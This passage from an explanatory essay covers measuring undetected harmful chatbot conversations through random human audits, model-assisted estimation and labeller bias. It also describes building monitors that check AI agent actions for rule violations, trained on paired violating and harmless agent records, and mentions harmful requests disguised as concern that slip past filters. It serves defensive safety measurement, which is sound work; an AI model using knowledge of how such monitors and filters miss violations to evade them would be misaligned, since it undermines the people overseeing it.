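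Outsiders can check little of this. In 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* found only three platforms that published prevalence (Facebook, YouTube and Snap), and Facebook's exact method was unclear. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential. AI companies have published a few prevalence figures. For example, Markov and colleagues found undesired content in 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, and OpenAI later reported signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. Estimating a rate of 0.05% to within about 20% of its value would take a random sample of about 200,000 messages.

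### Machine labels with a random human check

Few teams can pay people to read 200,000 messages, but a language model can label that many cheaply. Pinterest's model cut the cost per label by about 95%. When harms are rare, though, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If 0.1% of items violate a policy, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items will flag 0.19% of all items, nearly double the true prevalence. The usual correction subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of items flagged, then divides by the difference between the share of violations caught and the false alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates by having people label a random part of the sample. The correction assumes that the error rates are about the same for all kinds of content.

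Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption. The model labels everything and people label a random sample. As in Alonzo's doubly robust method, the model's errors in that sample correct the total:

Σ M + Σ V × (Y − M) / π

Here M is the model's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the model catches 200 of the 400 harmful unflagged conversations and wrongly marks 94 harmless ones, so it marks 294 in all. In the random sample of 945, reviewers would expect to find about 2 harmful conversations that the model missed and 1 harmless conversation that it wrongly marked. Scaling up these errors and correcting for them adds about 106 to the model's count, which brings the total to about 400.

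The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, but its precision depends on how many errors the model makes:

| Model | Errors among unflagged conversations | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 400 | 199 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly marks 0.1% | 294 | 171 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly marks 0.02% | 59 | 76 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly marks 1% | 980 | 312 |

Using no model is equivalent to labeling every conversation harmless, which produces 400 errors. A model that makes more than 400 errors gives a less precise estimate than using no model, even if it catches 90% of the harmful conversations. A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by giving the model's labels less weight when they don't make the estimate more precise.

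### How far machine labels can drift

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared machine and human labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, called 22% toxic. The model was more likely to wrongly flag comments that used "you" repeatedly. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of "you" or related words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

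This bias reverses one of the dataset's findings. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they write "you" more often. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 in Haiku's. To test whether the pronoun was responsible, Yue and Vance changed every "you" in a 5% sample to the third person and had Haiku label the comments again. About two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

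The usual correction increases the error. Haiku flagged about 65% of toxic comments and 19% of non-toxic ones, so the correction divides the slope by the difference, 0.46, and raises it to 2.02. Agreement with human labels isn't a reliable guide either. When each model had to flag as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku's labels matched the crowd's more closely than those of Google's Gemma model, but Haiku's still showed a rise, while Gemma's, like the crowd's, showed a fall.

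A random human check can catch the error. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses the model's scores to choose which comments people should label and to predict labels for the rest, then corrects the predictions with the human labels. Because each comment's probability of being chosen is known, the estimates of such slopes are unbiased however the model scores the comments. In simulated audits, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising slope.

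PPI++ is unbiased too, but for some combinations of model, dataset and statistic, its 95% intervals contained the true value in only 55% of audits. It samples uniformly, and a small uniform sample rarely includes the few comments in short threads that some of the statistics depend on heavily. A safety team looking for 400 harmful conversations among 94,450 has the same problem.

The human labels in this study can also be wrong. Most comments had only four raters, who saw each one without the comment it answered. When other raters saw that context for a subset of replies, they called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% in the original ratings. Haiku didn't over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so a team with chat logs should look for other patterns in its labeller's mistakes.

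### Exploration

An audit can also find training examples that a filter would miss. In the earlier retraining example, classifiers trained only on flagged conversations never learned to flag the 800 requests disguised as worry about a neighbour. If reviewers also read a random 1% of unflagged conversations, they will see about 8 of these requests. A quarter of the requests are harmful, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 8 is harmful. One in 8 exceeds the crude classifier's 10% threshold, so the next version would flag all 800. This works only if the company leaves unread conversations out of the training set instead of counting them as harmless.

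Exploration means making some decisions partly to learn from them. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, reports Kilbertus and colleagues' finding that policies trained on an existing policy's data may never reach the best policy if the existing one always accepts cases above a fixed score and rejects the rest. They can reach it if the existing policy gives every kind of case some chance of acceptance.

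Wei then asks how long exploration should continue. In a simplified version of the problem, a lender receives applicants it can't tell apart and learns whether one would repay only by making the loan. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, its best policy is to accept everyone until the results look bad enough, then stop for good. It should be more lenient at first, when it learns more from each loan. An unlucky start could still make it stop lending to people who would mostly have repaid. If the lender cares only about average profit over an unlimited future, it should never let the chance of acceptance fall to zero.

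Moderators have a stronger reason to keep exploring, because people who misuse chatbots change their methods, while Wei's applicants always repay at the same rate. Exploring is also less risky for moderators, because a company can read a random unflagged conversation without changing how it treats the user, while a lender has to make bad loans to learn from them. Leaving a random share of dangerous requests unblocked would be riskier than reading conversations.

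### Harmless twins

Random audits provide few harmful examples, so teams will still need red-team corpora and escalated conversations. They can collect these in a way that makes the source less informative about the label. For each escalated conversation, a computer could draw an unescalated one from the same product, language and week, and the team could store and format both the same way. Badgeley and colleagues matched their X-rays after the hospital had taken them, but matching during collection lets a team look for suitable harmless examples while they are still available.

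When people write the examples, they can match them much more closely. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, trained a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. They used GPT-5.6 to create 512 records of agents breaking a rule, each paired with a harmless version. Both records in a pair have the same goal and are identical up to the violation, where one detail differs, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. A model can't tell them apart by their source, topic or opening steps, though the later steps may differ in more ways.

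Gu and colleagues logged the monitor's errors, both the violations it missed and the safe steps it flagged, and used them to choose 328 of the 512 pairs. The other 184 cover kinds of violation that were rare in the existing data. During training, the monitor also wrote rules to explain its recurring false alarms. The researchers kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of the false alarms tested and none of the similar known violations, which could include the harmful halves of twins.

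They tested the monitor on 327 pairs from two benchmarks outside its training data. Each pair contained a safe and an unsafe attempt at the same task.

| Training so far | Judged both correctly | Flagged both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| Labelled examples, no twins | 70.9% | 15.3% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, with twins | 68.2% | 23.2% |
| Plus feedback from violations and false alarms | 75.5% | 16.5% |

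The finished monitor handled pairs from new sources well, but the table doesn't show that the twins were responsible. Accuracy on pairs fell slightly at the stage that introduced the twins, though that stage also changed the training method. In a separate test, leaving out all the red-team data made the monitor worse on every overall measure, but that data included the new violations as well as their twins. To isolate the effect of the twins, a team could train two classifiers on the same harmful examples, one with the twins and the other with an equal number of harmless examples from elsewhere, then compare them in a leave-one-dataset-out test.

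Whenever an attack fails, red teams already produce a natural twin for a classifier that judges answers. They should log every attempt, with the model they attacked, the number of tries and the judge's verdict, so that a later user can apply a different definition of success.

### Expense, exposure and privacy

A random audit is a slow way to find harm. Reviewers in the running example read about 236 unflagged conversations for each harmful one they find, compared with about 9 flagged ones. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* reports that TikTok's annotators take 35 to 80 seconds per video. At that speed, the audit's 945 reviews would take between 9 and 21 hours, but reading an hour-long conversation would take much longer than labeling a short video. The audit still requires much less reading than the 5,550 flagged conversations do, and it is the only step that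 measures what the filter missed.

Audits expose reviewers to harmful material less often than the flagged queue does. About 4 of the 945 audited conversations are harmful, compared with about one in nine of the flagged ones. Concentrating the audit on conversations with middling scores would raise the number to about 18. Pinterest and TikTok say that using models for most of the labelling reduces people's exposure to distressing material.

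Privacy is a more serious objection, because about 941 of the 945 conversations are harmless and no filter had flagged any of them. Pinterest addresses this by sampling content instead of users and never acting against anyone based on these labels. These safeguards are less reassuring for chatbots, whose users generally expect their conversations to be private. Existing rules may also prevent an audit. Anthropic gives a flag as an example of what can allow its staff to read a conversation with its most capable models, but drawing a conversation at random doesn't flag it. OpenAI's zero-retention service keeps no conversations for staff to read.

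A company could audit only users who consent, but the results would describe only those users. If people with something to hide refuse, the audit will underestimate harm, and weighting can't correct for people who had no chance of being selected. A better compromise may be to have a model label all the traffic and people read only a small random sample, with identifying details removed. With the most accurate model in the earlier table, 945 human reviews give the same precision as about 6,100 would without a model, so people would read about 5,000 fewer private conversations.
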